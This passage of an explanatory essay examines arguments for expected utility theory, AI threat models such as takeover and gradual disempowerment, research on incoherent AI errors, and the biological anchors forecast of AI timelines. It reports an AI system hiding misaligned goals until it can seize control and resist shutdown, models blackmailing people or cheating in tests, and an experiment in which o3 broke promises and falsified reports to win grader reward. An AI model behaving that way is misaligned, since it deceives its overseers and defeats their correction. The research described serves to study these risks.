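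The second premise is that advanced AI will not be exploitable. Bales points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. For example, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Companies still use majority votes despite fierce competition, presumably because few people can exploit a board's circular preferences for money. Perfectly consistent preferences also take a lot of computation, and they don't protect anyone from fraud or threats. Developers might do better to spend the same effort on making a system harder to fool.

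Yudkowsky has a partial answer to this. He accepts that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute, but expects that people couldn't spot the remaining mistakes of a much more intelligent system, so it would look consistent to us. That seems plausible for mistakes caused by limited computing power, but it doesn't cover a preference gap, which is not a mistake.

The third premise is that it would be useful to know that an AI system maximises expected utility. Bales replies that any behaviour fits that description. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These trades still maximise expected utility if the agent wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Predicting what a system will do therefore also requires assumptions about what it is likely to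 want.

This third objection seems the most damaging, because it applies even if every theorem is as strong as Yudkowsky hoped. The conclusion that an AI system would seek resources comes mostly from assumptions about its goals, for example that they are large in scope and never fully satisfied. Bales still thinks the risk of exploitation will push AI systems some way towards maximizing expected utility, and recommends using expected utility theory alongside other models.

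### Three rivals and the axioms they drop

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) surveys theories that philosophers and economists have proposed in place of expected utility. Each drops or weakens at least one axiom.

The simplest rival drops completeness. Someone may have no preference between a career in the army and one in the priesthood, even if the army raises its pay slightly. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed how to represent such preferences with a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Under one version of the theory, the agent may choose any option unless all the functions rank the same alternative above it.

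Another rival replaces exact probabilities with ranges. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black and yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. An agent can make both choices if it lets the probability of black range from zero to two thirds and judges each bet by its worst case. It values the bet on red at 1/3 of the prize and the one on black at 0, and it values "black or yellow" at 2/3 and "red or yellow" at 1/3. This agent violates the sure-thing principle, which is roughly Savage's version of independence. Other theories that use ranges give up completeness instead, as DiGiovanni does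 in suspending judgement about far-reaching consequences.

Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, drops independence to make room for caution. For a gamble with two outcomes, the agent starts from the utility of the worse one and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p) instead of by its probability p:

u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to good outcomes that it might not get. Suppose it enjoys a second cup of coffee as much as the first. It still prefers one cup for certain, worth 1, to an even chance of two cups or none, worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Under ordinary expected utility, the agent would have this preference only if it enjoyed the second cup less than the first.

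The theory also fits a pattern of choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies under expected utility that $5 million is worth more than 1.1, and the second that it is worth less than 1.1. Under the rival theory, with r(p) = p² and a utility of 2 for $5 million, the preferred option has the higher value in both choices, by 0.020 to 0.012 in the first and 1 to 0.990 in the second.

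### What it costs to drop independence

Yudkowsky would reply that an agent with these preferences can lose money, and he is right about some such agents. Suppose a risk-weighted agent with the numbers above holds a ticket that pays $1 million with probability 89%. Otherwise, it gets a second draw, with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. For a penny, it can replace the second draw with a certain $1 million. It pays, because it would rather have $1 million for sure. Then it learns that it is in the remaining 11%. It now values the second draw at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and the $1 million at 1. It pays another penny to change back, which leaves it with the draw it started with and two pennies less.

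*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) defends such agents with resolute choice, an idea from the philosopher Edward McClennen. The agent picks the best plan before it knows what will happen and then sticks to it. After choosing the certain $1 million, it refuses to change back, so it doesn't lose the second penny. The post compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to derive from his other postulates. In the nineteenth century, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky dropped it and found a consistent geometry.

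Resolute choice requires more of an agent than Thornley's rule does. Under Thornley's rule, the owner of the album refuses a scratched egg they didn't prefer to the album anyway, whereas the resolute gambler turns down a second draw they would rather take, considering only what can still happen. Thornley complained in the comments that the post doesn't address the arguments against resolute choice. So completeness looks easier to give up than independence.

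In both defences, the agent takes account of options or events that are no longer possible. In 1988 Peter Hammond proved that an agent must satisfy independence if it always follows through on its plans and chooses by considering only what is still possible. The forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* sets out a stronger result. Its premises cover every possible finite sequence of choices and require that a tiny change in the odds never makes an acceptable choice suddenly unacceptable. These premises hold if and only if the agent's behaviour maximises expected utility.

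This supports expected utility better than more examples with pizza would, because we can see exactly what a critic has to deny. DiGiovanni replied, in the comments on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, that such results show only how we can describe an agent's behaviour, not whether its preferences should be complete while it is still deciding. Predictions about AI are concerned with behaviour, so for them the dispute is mostly about whether a capable system would ignore options it has already passed up. People often don't ignore them, for example when they keep a promise that has become inconvenient, and developers might want AI systems to keep promises too.

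### A tie between worse and better

An agent can also satisfy all of the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility and still fail to prefer an option that is better in every possible case. Li and Jingni Yang proved this, as Li describes in *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026).

For example, suppose someone picks a whole number at random, with every number equally likely. Each number must have a probability of zero, because otherwise the total would exceed one. Savage's axioms allow such probabilities. One option gives nothing whichever number is picked. The other gives 1 unit of utility if the number is 1, half a unit if it is 2, a third if it is 3, and so on, so it is always better. But the first thousand numbers together have a probability of zero, and every later number gives less than a thousandth of a unit, so the second option's expected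 utility is less than a thousandth. The same reasoning works for a million or a billion, so the expected utility must be zero, and the agent is indifferent between the two options.

This is a poor reason to reject expected utility, and Li doesn't claim that the theory is wrong. Most mathematicians add up infinitely many probabilities by a stricter rule that excludes this lottery, and *Savage Without Monotonicity* lists several other restrictions that block the problem. But one of the theorems most often cited for the claim that expected utility prevents dominated choices does not guarantee even that by itself.

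### Does the number of theorems count?

In a 2021 discussion that Thornley quotes, Yudkowsky said that only one structure has a dozen mathematical "spotlights" pointing at it, "even though people have occasionally looked for alternatives". This comes close to a no-alternatives argument, but Yudkowsky knows that alternatives exist. His premise is that none of them has as much support, which makes expected utility at most the best available theory.

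The number of theorems is weak evidence even for that. Theorists who have looked for axioms equivalent to a rival theory have often found them. A theorem for Buchak's theory derives an agent's probabilities, utilities and attitude to risk from its preferences, and several theories of imprecise probability have similar theorems. Expected utility has been the standard theory since the 1940s, so we would expect people to have proved more theorems about it whether or not it is the only sound theory.

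Suppose you give a 50% probability to the claim that expected utility is the only sound theory. If the claim is true, you would be 90% sure of finding many theorems that lead to expected utility and few that lead to its rivals. If other theories are just as sound and have had equal attention, you might expect such a lopsided record only 20% of the time. Finding it would then raise your confidence in the claim to 82%. But if other theories are just as sound and most of the work went into expected utility, you might expect the same record 75% of the time, and your confidence should rise only to 55%.

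The theorems also overlap. Several assume completeness, and proving more theorems from an assumption doesn't provide evidence that it is true. Like the ten search teams that all overlook the same things, twelve results with a shared premise can provide little more evidence than one.

Critics of expected utility make the same mistake when they treat the number of rival theories as evidence against it. *On The Independence Axiom* lists several theories that relax independence and infers from their agreement that the axiom is too strong. Thornley objected that two of these theories, including cumulative prospect theory by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describe how people choose, not how they should. Any accurate description of people's choices has to drop independence because many people violate it, but that tells us little about what a rational agent would do.

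Researchers could now separate the merits of these theories from the attention they have received. AI systems can prove theorems quickly, so researchers could use the same amount of computing on each theory to search for the most plausible premises that lead to it. Other people could then rate the premises without knowing which theory they support. If the premises for expected utility were still rated much more plausible than the rest, it would be much harder to attribute the theory's lead to its popularity.

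## Does the lack of a rival make a threat model more credible?

People who expect a capable AI system to maximise expected utility often go on to adopt a particular threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause serious harm. In this threat model, a single system becomes far more capable than people while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. It cooperates while it is weak, because the developers could still change or delete it. Once it is strong enough, it seizes control to secure resources and prevent a shutdown. Yudkowsky described such a takeover in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

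For years the default threat model was an AI takeover. It got most of the attention, but it was never the only one. Bostrom's own book has a chapter on worlds in which many AI systems compete, and other people worried about terrorists or armies using AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, still calls takeover the most commonly discussed way superhuman AI could threaten humanity's survival.

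### Slower ways to lose control

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called the sudden AI takeover a stereotype in *What failure looks like* (2019) and described two failures he found more realistic. In the first, AI gets very good at reaching goals that people can measure, which are not quite the goals they care about. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and might later do so by suppressing complaints and hiding its own mistakes. People fix the worst of these problems for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

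In Christiano's second failure, training produces systems that seek influence. Such a system has a good reason to score well in training, so high scores don't rule out this failure. People use many of these systems throughout the economy, and the systems behave well as long as that serves their goals. Then a war or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover. This is fairly close to the old threat model, and Christiano says his expectations look more like the stereotype of AI catastrophe if AI progress is fast enough. He also says none of his concerns are new.

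In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a failure that doesn't require any AI system to have a hidden motive. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI takes over most work, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't, and a state that relies on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. People could then permanently lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

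Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people would notice, organise and fight back. This is a good objection to the idea that the decline would be smooth, but Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička also suggests another threat model: he thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before such AI exists.

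### Risks that add up

In the theorem of Dawid and colleagues, a theory with more alternatives is less likely to be correct. But several threat models can be correct at once. A bridge can have both rusty cables and weak foundations, and an engineer who discovers the weak foundations has no reason to worry less about the cables.

Suppose you give a takeover a 10% chance. Then you read about gradual disempowerment and give that 10% too. If the two risks are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance of at least one is 19%. The takeover is exactly as likely as before, and the total risk has nearly doubled. (The total would be 20% if the two could never happen together, and only 10% if neither ever happened without the other.)

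Knowing of another risk lowers the probability of a takeover given that at least one of these disasters happens, from 100% to 53% (10/19). It doesn't change the overall probability of a takeover, though the two are easy to confuse. In 2021, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) and to divide the probability between five scenarios and "other scenarios". About a quarter went to "other". A researcher who thinks such a catastrophe almost certain and one who thinks it almost impossible could give identical answers, so the survey can't show how likely anyone thought a takeover was.

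A new threat model also shouldn't raise your total if you had already allowed for it. Someone who had kept 10% for "something else" can move part of that to gradual disempowerment. But the fault-tree experiments suggest that people tend to leave too little for unlisted causes, so they will often have to raise the total.

A new threat model can still make an old one less likely in two ways. One failure may happen first and prevent the other, since a takeover is hardly possible if people have already handed everything over. Or the new threat model may come with evidence against a step in the old one.

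### Would a capable AI fail consistently?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer evidence of that second kind. A takeover requires a system that sticks to its wrong goal through a long series of actions. Hägele and colleagues, most of them connected with Anthropic, asked whether AI systems fail like that or are more of a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal at all. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

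Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes are all random scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested this on science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were, even when comparing attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was less clear. In one family of models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog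 post gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with danger, because it is only variance's share of the total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.04, so 40% of its error is incoherent. A larger model might have 0.005 and 0.015. Its incoherence is 75%, but its total error is only a fifth as large, so it would be much better at carrying out a long plan. RobertM also complained that the paper stressed the few experiments in which larger models were more incoherent.

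The researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and they revised the blog post. But one of them replied that it would still be good news if a model's departures from its training goal were mostly random, because different copies of the model wouldn't pursue the same unintended goal, and no single copy would pursue one for long. That seems right for goals that a model picks up by accident, but it doesn't help if training itself rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues accept this, and expect that consistent errors would then come to dominate as models improve. Their own tasks had clear right answers, so they would not have seen this happen.

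Their results are therefore modest evidence against one route to a takeover. They don't lower the total risk by the same amount, because a system that fails at random can also cause serious accidents.

### "Nobody has described another way it could fail"

This remark can lead to two conclusions. The first, that a takeover is likely, doesn't follow because a takeover doesn't become more likely when other dangers are absent. The second, that we will be safe once we have prevented a takeover, would follow only if the list of dangers were complete, and the list has kept growing. Someone who relied on the list in 2018 might have concluded that making every AI system do what its owner wants was enough, but that would not stop gradual disempowerment.

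Nielsen describes the opposite mistake. Many people find it hard to believe that machines could escape human control, so they dismiss the whole idea that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Nielsen worries more about the power AI would give to whoever controls it, for example by helping a cult design a virus. In the example with two 10% risks, someone who becomes certain that a takeover is impossible should lower the total from 19% to 10%, not to zero.

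### "Nobody knows how to align it, so it will be misaligned"

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to align a system much more intelligent than people. They also argue that we should expect failure because training produces preferences nobody can predict, and very few of the possible preferences would be good for us. People who repeat the argument often omit this reason and go straight from "no known method" to "misaligned".

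That shortcut leaves out two possibilities. Today's methods might work even though nobody can show that they will. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone found out how it relieves pain. They could test it on one patient after another, though, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think we will get only one try with an AI that could defeat us. Somebody might also find a better method in time. Suppose today's methods have a 40% chance of being good enough and, if they aren't, researchers have a 30% chance of finding something better before anyone builds the system. The chance that the system is misaligned is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, which would be an appalling risk but far from a certainty.

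Kulveit and colleagues also write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They are careful to conclude only that the risk is substantial. Few people had looked for a plan by then, so the lack of one was weak evidence that none exists.

### "Nobody has shown a path to catastrophe, so we are safe"

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and thinks we should go ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander replies that "it'll be fine" doesn't follow from "we have no idea what will happen". He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no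 idea what the aliens wanted, and that would not reassure us.

Alexander considers three ways to fill the gap in Cowen's argument. The first is to say that new inventions have never wiped out humanity. But more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, and it isn't obvious which comparison is right. The second is to say that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but by that reasoning we could make the starship safer just by thinking of more reasons for its visit. The third is to treat anything unproven as false. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

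Christiano gives another reason not to demand a specific path: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." If there were 500 detailed, mutually exclusive stories, each with a 0.02% chance, every one would sound far-fetched, yet the total risk would be 10%. Judging the stories one at a time could easily lead us to dismiss a real danger. Failing to find a path can still be evidence of safety if people have searched properly. If several teams of experts tried to work out how an AI could take over, and every plan failed at the same step, that would be a good reason to worry less.

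Alexander's own rule, that you should give a 50% probability to any statement you know nothing about, isn't much better than the fallacy. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50% to "it will kill everyone", 50% to "it will make everyone rich" and 50% to "it will change very little". These add up to 150%, so ignorance alone doesn't support a prediction of either safety or doom. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, and his estimate of 33% comes from thinking about the question at length.

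### Must a threat model explain today's AI?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a better objection to the takeover threat model. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing AI systems, rather than for a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day, they point out, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare the suspicion that AI is only pretending to be friendly to the suspicion that a colleague who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everybody.

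Yudkowsky and Soares cite some present-day evidence of "alien drives", such as models blackmailing people in tests or cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are very human. One commenter on their essay replied that this makes little difference, because a person with superhuman abilities might be just as dangerous. Another said there are good reasons to expect the worst behaviour only from much more capable systems.

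How much the lack of plotting matters depends on what the threat model predicts for today's AI. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI will turn on people once it is capable enough. You would expect today's systems to show no sign of this 90% of the time if the threat model is right and 99% of the time if it is wrong. Seeing no sign should then lower your estimate only from 30% to 28%. If the 90% were 50% instead, your estimate should fall to 18%. Yudkowsky and Soares can defend the first set of numbers, since a weak system would gain nothing by attacking, but they then have to accept that years of observation have hardly tested their view.

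They also give little weight to friendly behaviour and more to bad behaviour. This is partly fair, because developers train models to be friendly, so we would expect friendliness whatever the models' goals. Blackmail, however, is surprising if it is easy to make AI nice. But evidence that it is hard to make AI nice falls far short of showing that AI will kill everyone. An Effective Altruism Forum user takes a middle position in *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, agreeing with Barnett and colleagues that a theory needs evidence. The user notes that pessimists give very different arguments, and treats this as a reason to avoid high probabilities of doom but a weaker reason to think the risk is low.

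Barnett and colleagues also argue that developers can keep making AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Whether this will keep working depends partly on what the models learn from the fixes. A model might learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever gets a high score. The two kinds of model would look equally well behaved as long as good behaviour scored well.

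### An experiment on what models are aiming for

Unlike most, these threat models are competing explanations of the same evidence, so an argument from the lack of alternatives could work in principle. But an alternative is already known, so it is better to test the two explanations against each other. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

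The researchers generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work in training) rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished at all costs. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same task. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leaders want, so the model could not simply imitate an AI in the text. Stating these preferences in the instructions would have been simpler, but the model might have treated them as false or as part of a test.

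Højmark and colleagues used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
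|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that cared only about what OpenAI's leaders wanted would have broken more promises in the second case, when the leaders preferred a finished task. A model that failed at random would have broken about as many in both cases. The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

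The later version might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and set users, OpenAI's leaders and European law against each other as well as against the grader. During training, the grader gained influence over the model's choices, while the balance between the other three changed much less. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but it did badly with the model trained to please users.

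The result is good evidence that this training run made the model more inclined to pursue high scores, at least on tasks like these. It doesn't tell us how often released models behave this way, because those also go through safety training. It also doesn't settle whether the takeover threat model is right. Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a model that pursues high scores for their own sake from one that pursues them to protect some other goal, as Christiano's influence-seeking systems would. One possible test is to train copies of the model on documents stating that nobody will ever score or retrain it again. A model whose only goal was high scores would then have nothing left to pursue, while one with another goal might begin to pursue it.

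## Should one believe the least bad forecast?

How urgent these threats are depends on when AI will be capable enough to pose them. No method for forecasting this has a long record of success, so people who need a date usually turn to the most careful model they can find. For several years that was the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Cotra wanted to know when somebody would build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

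### Counting the computation in a brain

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Scott Alexander explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations (single additions or multiplications) per second. Cotra assumed that an AI system would need ten times as many, because human designs are often less efficient than evolved ones. She then used the known relationship between the size of a neural network and the computation needed to train it. That computation also depends on how long the system has to wait to find out whether it did well, so she made three estimates for different waiting times. She based three more estimates on biology.

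| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, feedback after minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Computation in one human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
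| Computation in all animal brains during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The highest estimate is 10^17 times the lowest. The weights add up to 90%, which leaves 10% for the possibility that none of the six is right.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^33 operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than all the money in the world. Cotra expected the number of operations needed to halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and the price of an operation to halve about every two and a half years. If both halve every two and a half years, the cost falls by a factor of 256 per decade, to about $150 billion in 2040. She also expected spending on the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, which gives about $180 billion in 2040. On these simplified figures, somebody could pay for the run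 in about 2040. Cotra put a wide range around each estimate and gave weight to higher costs. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### "We don't know a better method"

Yudkowsky attacked the report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of several forecasters. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted that computers would match that speed and reach human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. A foolish character called Humbali insists that "for lack of anything better" a forecast made before then should centre on 2010. Yudkowsky answers that an irrelevant number doesn't become relevant because nobody has another one. A brain also runs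 on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once we can supply a computer with that much power.

The dialogue then turns to someone who, in about 2006, added up all the computation done by brains during evolution and concluded that AI would take 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky says he found this figure absurdly high at the time. Cotra's imaginary defender replies that people in 2006 knew no way to produce a mind with less computation than evolution used, "just as we currently don't know better methods than gradient descent". By this reasoning, Cotra's estimate is the best available now, as the older one was in 2006.

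Yudkowsky accepts that hardly anyone in 2006 could have known that gradient descent would be the more efficient method. But he thinks people could have known that some more efficient method would be found, because "knowledge is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". People seldom forget an efficient method, and AI companies have good reason to look for better ones. The most efficient known method will therefore tend to improve, and a forecast that assumes today's will tend to give too late a date.

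A good reply to "it's the best estimate we have" is that if you expect your next estimate to be lower, you should lower this one now, as Yudkowsky's rule about absent evidence implies. Cotra had tried to do that by assuming that the required computation halves every two to three years, but Yudkowsky thought this was much too slow. He pointed out that, at that rate, a programmer using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computation. Nobody could have done that in 2006, even with that much more computation, because networks with many layers did not yet work.

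However, better knowledge makes a forecast too late only if the compute-intensive method would have worked. Moravec's date was too early, partly because he had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky also suspected that Cotra's route would never produce human-level AI, in which case the computation actually required might have been higher than her estimate. When the defender objects that he can't have it both ways, Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that". He then separates his claim that we can learn very little from the calculation from his expectation, held for other reasons, that AI will arrive sooner.

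### A latest date but no earliest date

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI the way Cotra's calculation described, but he argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the calculation was still useful. He reasoned that by 2060 companies would be able to afford almost any training run one could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to find something better. He would therefore be mildly surprised if nobody had built transformative AI by then. He put the chance at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

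This use of the model avoids the no-alternatives argument. If one route works and will be affordable by 2060, that sets a latest date, and any unconceived alternative can only bring the date forward. But knowing only one route doesn't set an earliest date, because someone may find a cheaper one at any time. Karnofsky's reasoning was weaker when he also set an upper limit of 50% on the chance by 2036. He had several reasons, including the time it takes to assemble training data, but one was that he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different approach within 15 years. In 2021 nobody would have seen such a reason unless they already had a good idea of what the approach was.

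### What went wrong with the forecast

Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that forecasters now mostly give dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra's median of 2052 no longer looks plausible. But much of her model held up. AI improved mainly because companies used more computation, as she had assumed, and she was close on how much they would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper.

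The largest error was in the rate at which algorithms improve. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold per year, as did Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of the model in 2023. In 2025 John Crox compared this forecast with data from the research group Epoch AI and found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold per year. The table shows the growth of computation and of algorithmic efficiency separately, with small differences due to rounding. The last row gives the time needed for a trillionfold increase at each rate, because Alexander describes the distance from 2020 to human-level AI as about twelve factors of ten.

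| | Cotra's expectation | With only the algorithms corrected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computation per year | 2.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Improvement in algorithms per year | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Growth in effective compute per year | 3.6-fold | 8.3-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Years for a trillionfold increase | 22 | 13 | 12 |

About nine of the ten lost years come from the algorithms. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's version, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

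Cotra had taken her rate mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019, matching the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest took 44 times less computation, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities that transformative AI needs. Later research suggested the opposite. People have already found most of the big improvements on an easy, familiar task, while much more is left to find at the frontier.

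In the comments on his own post at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends Cotra by saying that this study was the only one of its kind when she wrote. He is nearly right, but Cotra's report names another, by Katja Grace in 2013, which she decided not to examine in detail. A colleague who knew that study told her it suggested a similar or slightly slower rate, so it would not have helped her. Using the 2020 study without adjustment would not have helped either, since halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement per year. Cotra chose a reasonable source but was wrong to treat its figure as a good guide to a different kind of task. She did warn readers that she had done "very little research" on this part.

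Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research noticed the problem two years after the report came out. He wrote that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities like the rate of algorithmic progress instead of ranges that could change over time. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter, found another weakness, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how the algorithms of 2020 compared with the brain by looking at how human designs in general compare with evolved ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. This method would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, but even at the slow rate of progress she assumed, algorithms become nearly 200 times as efficient in 20 years.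 This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that we can't learn from biology how much AI researchers know at a given time.

Another commenter suspected that Cotra had started from her conclusion. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the commenter thought, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander looked into this and came to believe it less, because the other numbers were more or less correct. The commenter replied that when Cotra moved her forecast to 2040 in 2022, she had found about five reasons to shorten it, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. So she could have reached a different date, but that doesn't show that anyone's expectations influenced her.

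### How well did Yudkowsky do?

Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky reasoned that either deep learning would succeed early or people would have decades to find something better and probably would. So far, deep learning has succeeded early.

His expectations about particular methods were much less accurate. He suspected that the GPT design would level off soon after GPT-3, and that a version scaled up to the size of a brain would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Five years later, much larger descendants of GPT-3 were settling famous open problems in mathematics. He had doubted the route that worked, although he could say that he meant the exact design of 2021, which developers have since changed in many ways. He also did not expect much from mixture-of-experts, a technique that uses only some parts of a network for each piece of text.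 Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta have since built leading models with it.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit. It argues that much of the recent speed-up came from letting models do more computation while they answer a question, which Cotra had not modelled and which is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter replied that this soon costs more than hiring people, so it barely alters the long-run trend. Alexander also considers the change too small to count as a new paradigm, and gradient descent still trains the leading systems. But Yudkowsky had written that even a modest advance within deep learning could invalidate the calculation, so his argument about accumulating knowledge doesn't depend on who is right. The argument correctly predicted the direction of Cotra's error, but it could not have supplied a better date. Yudkowsky's own record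 with dates is poor. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic estimate for AI that rapidly improves itself.

The same post criticises how Cotra combined her anchors. When a rough calculation multiplies five estimates, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one estimate has nothing to do with the question, the result can be off by any amount. Alexander had defended Cotra by saying that her most extreme anchors cancelled each other out. The post compares this to an economist who forecasts normal growth next year, with a 10% chance that Christ returns and ends all work and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with new technology. These two scenarios might also cancel out, but including them would give one reason to question the economist's other numbers.

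### A curve that always reaches infinity

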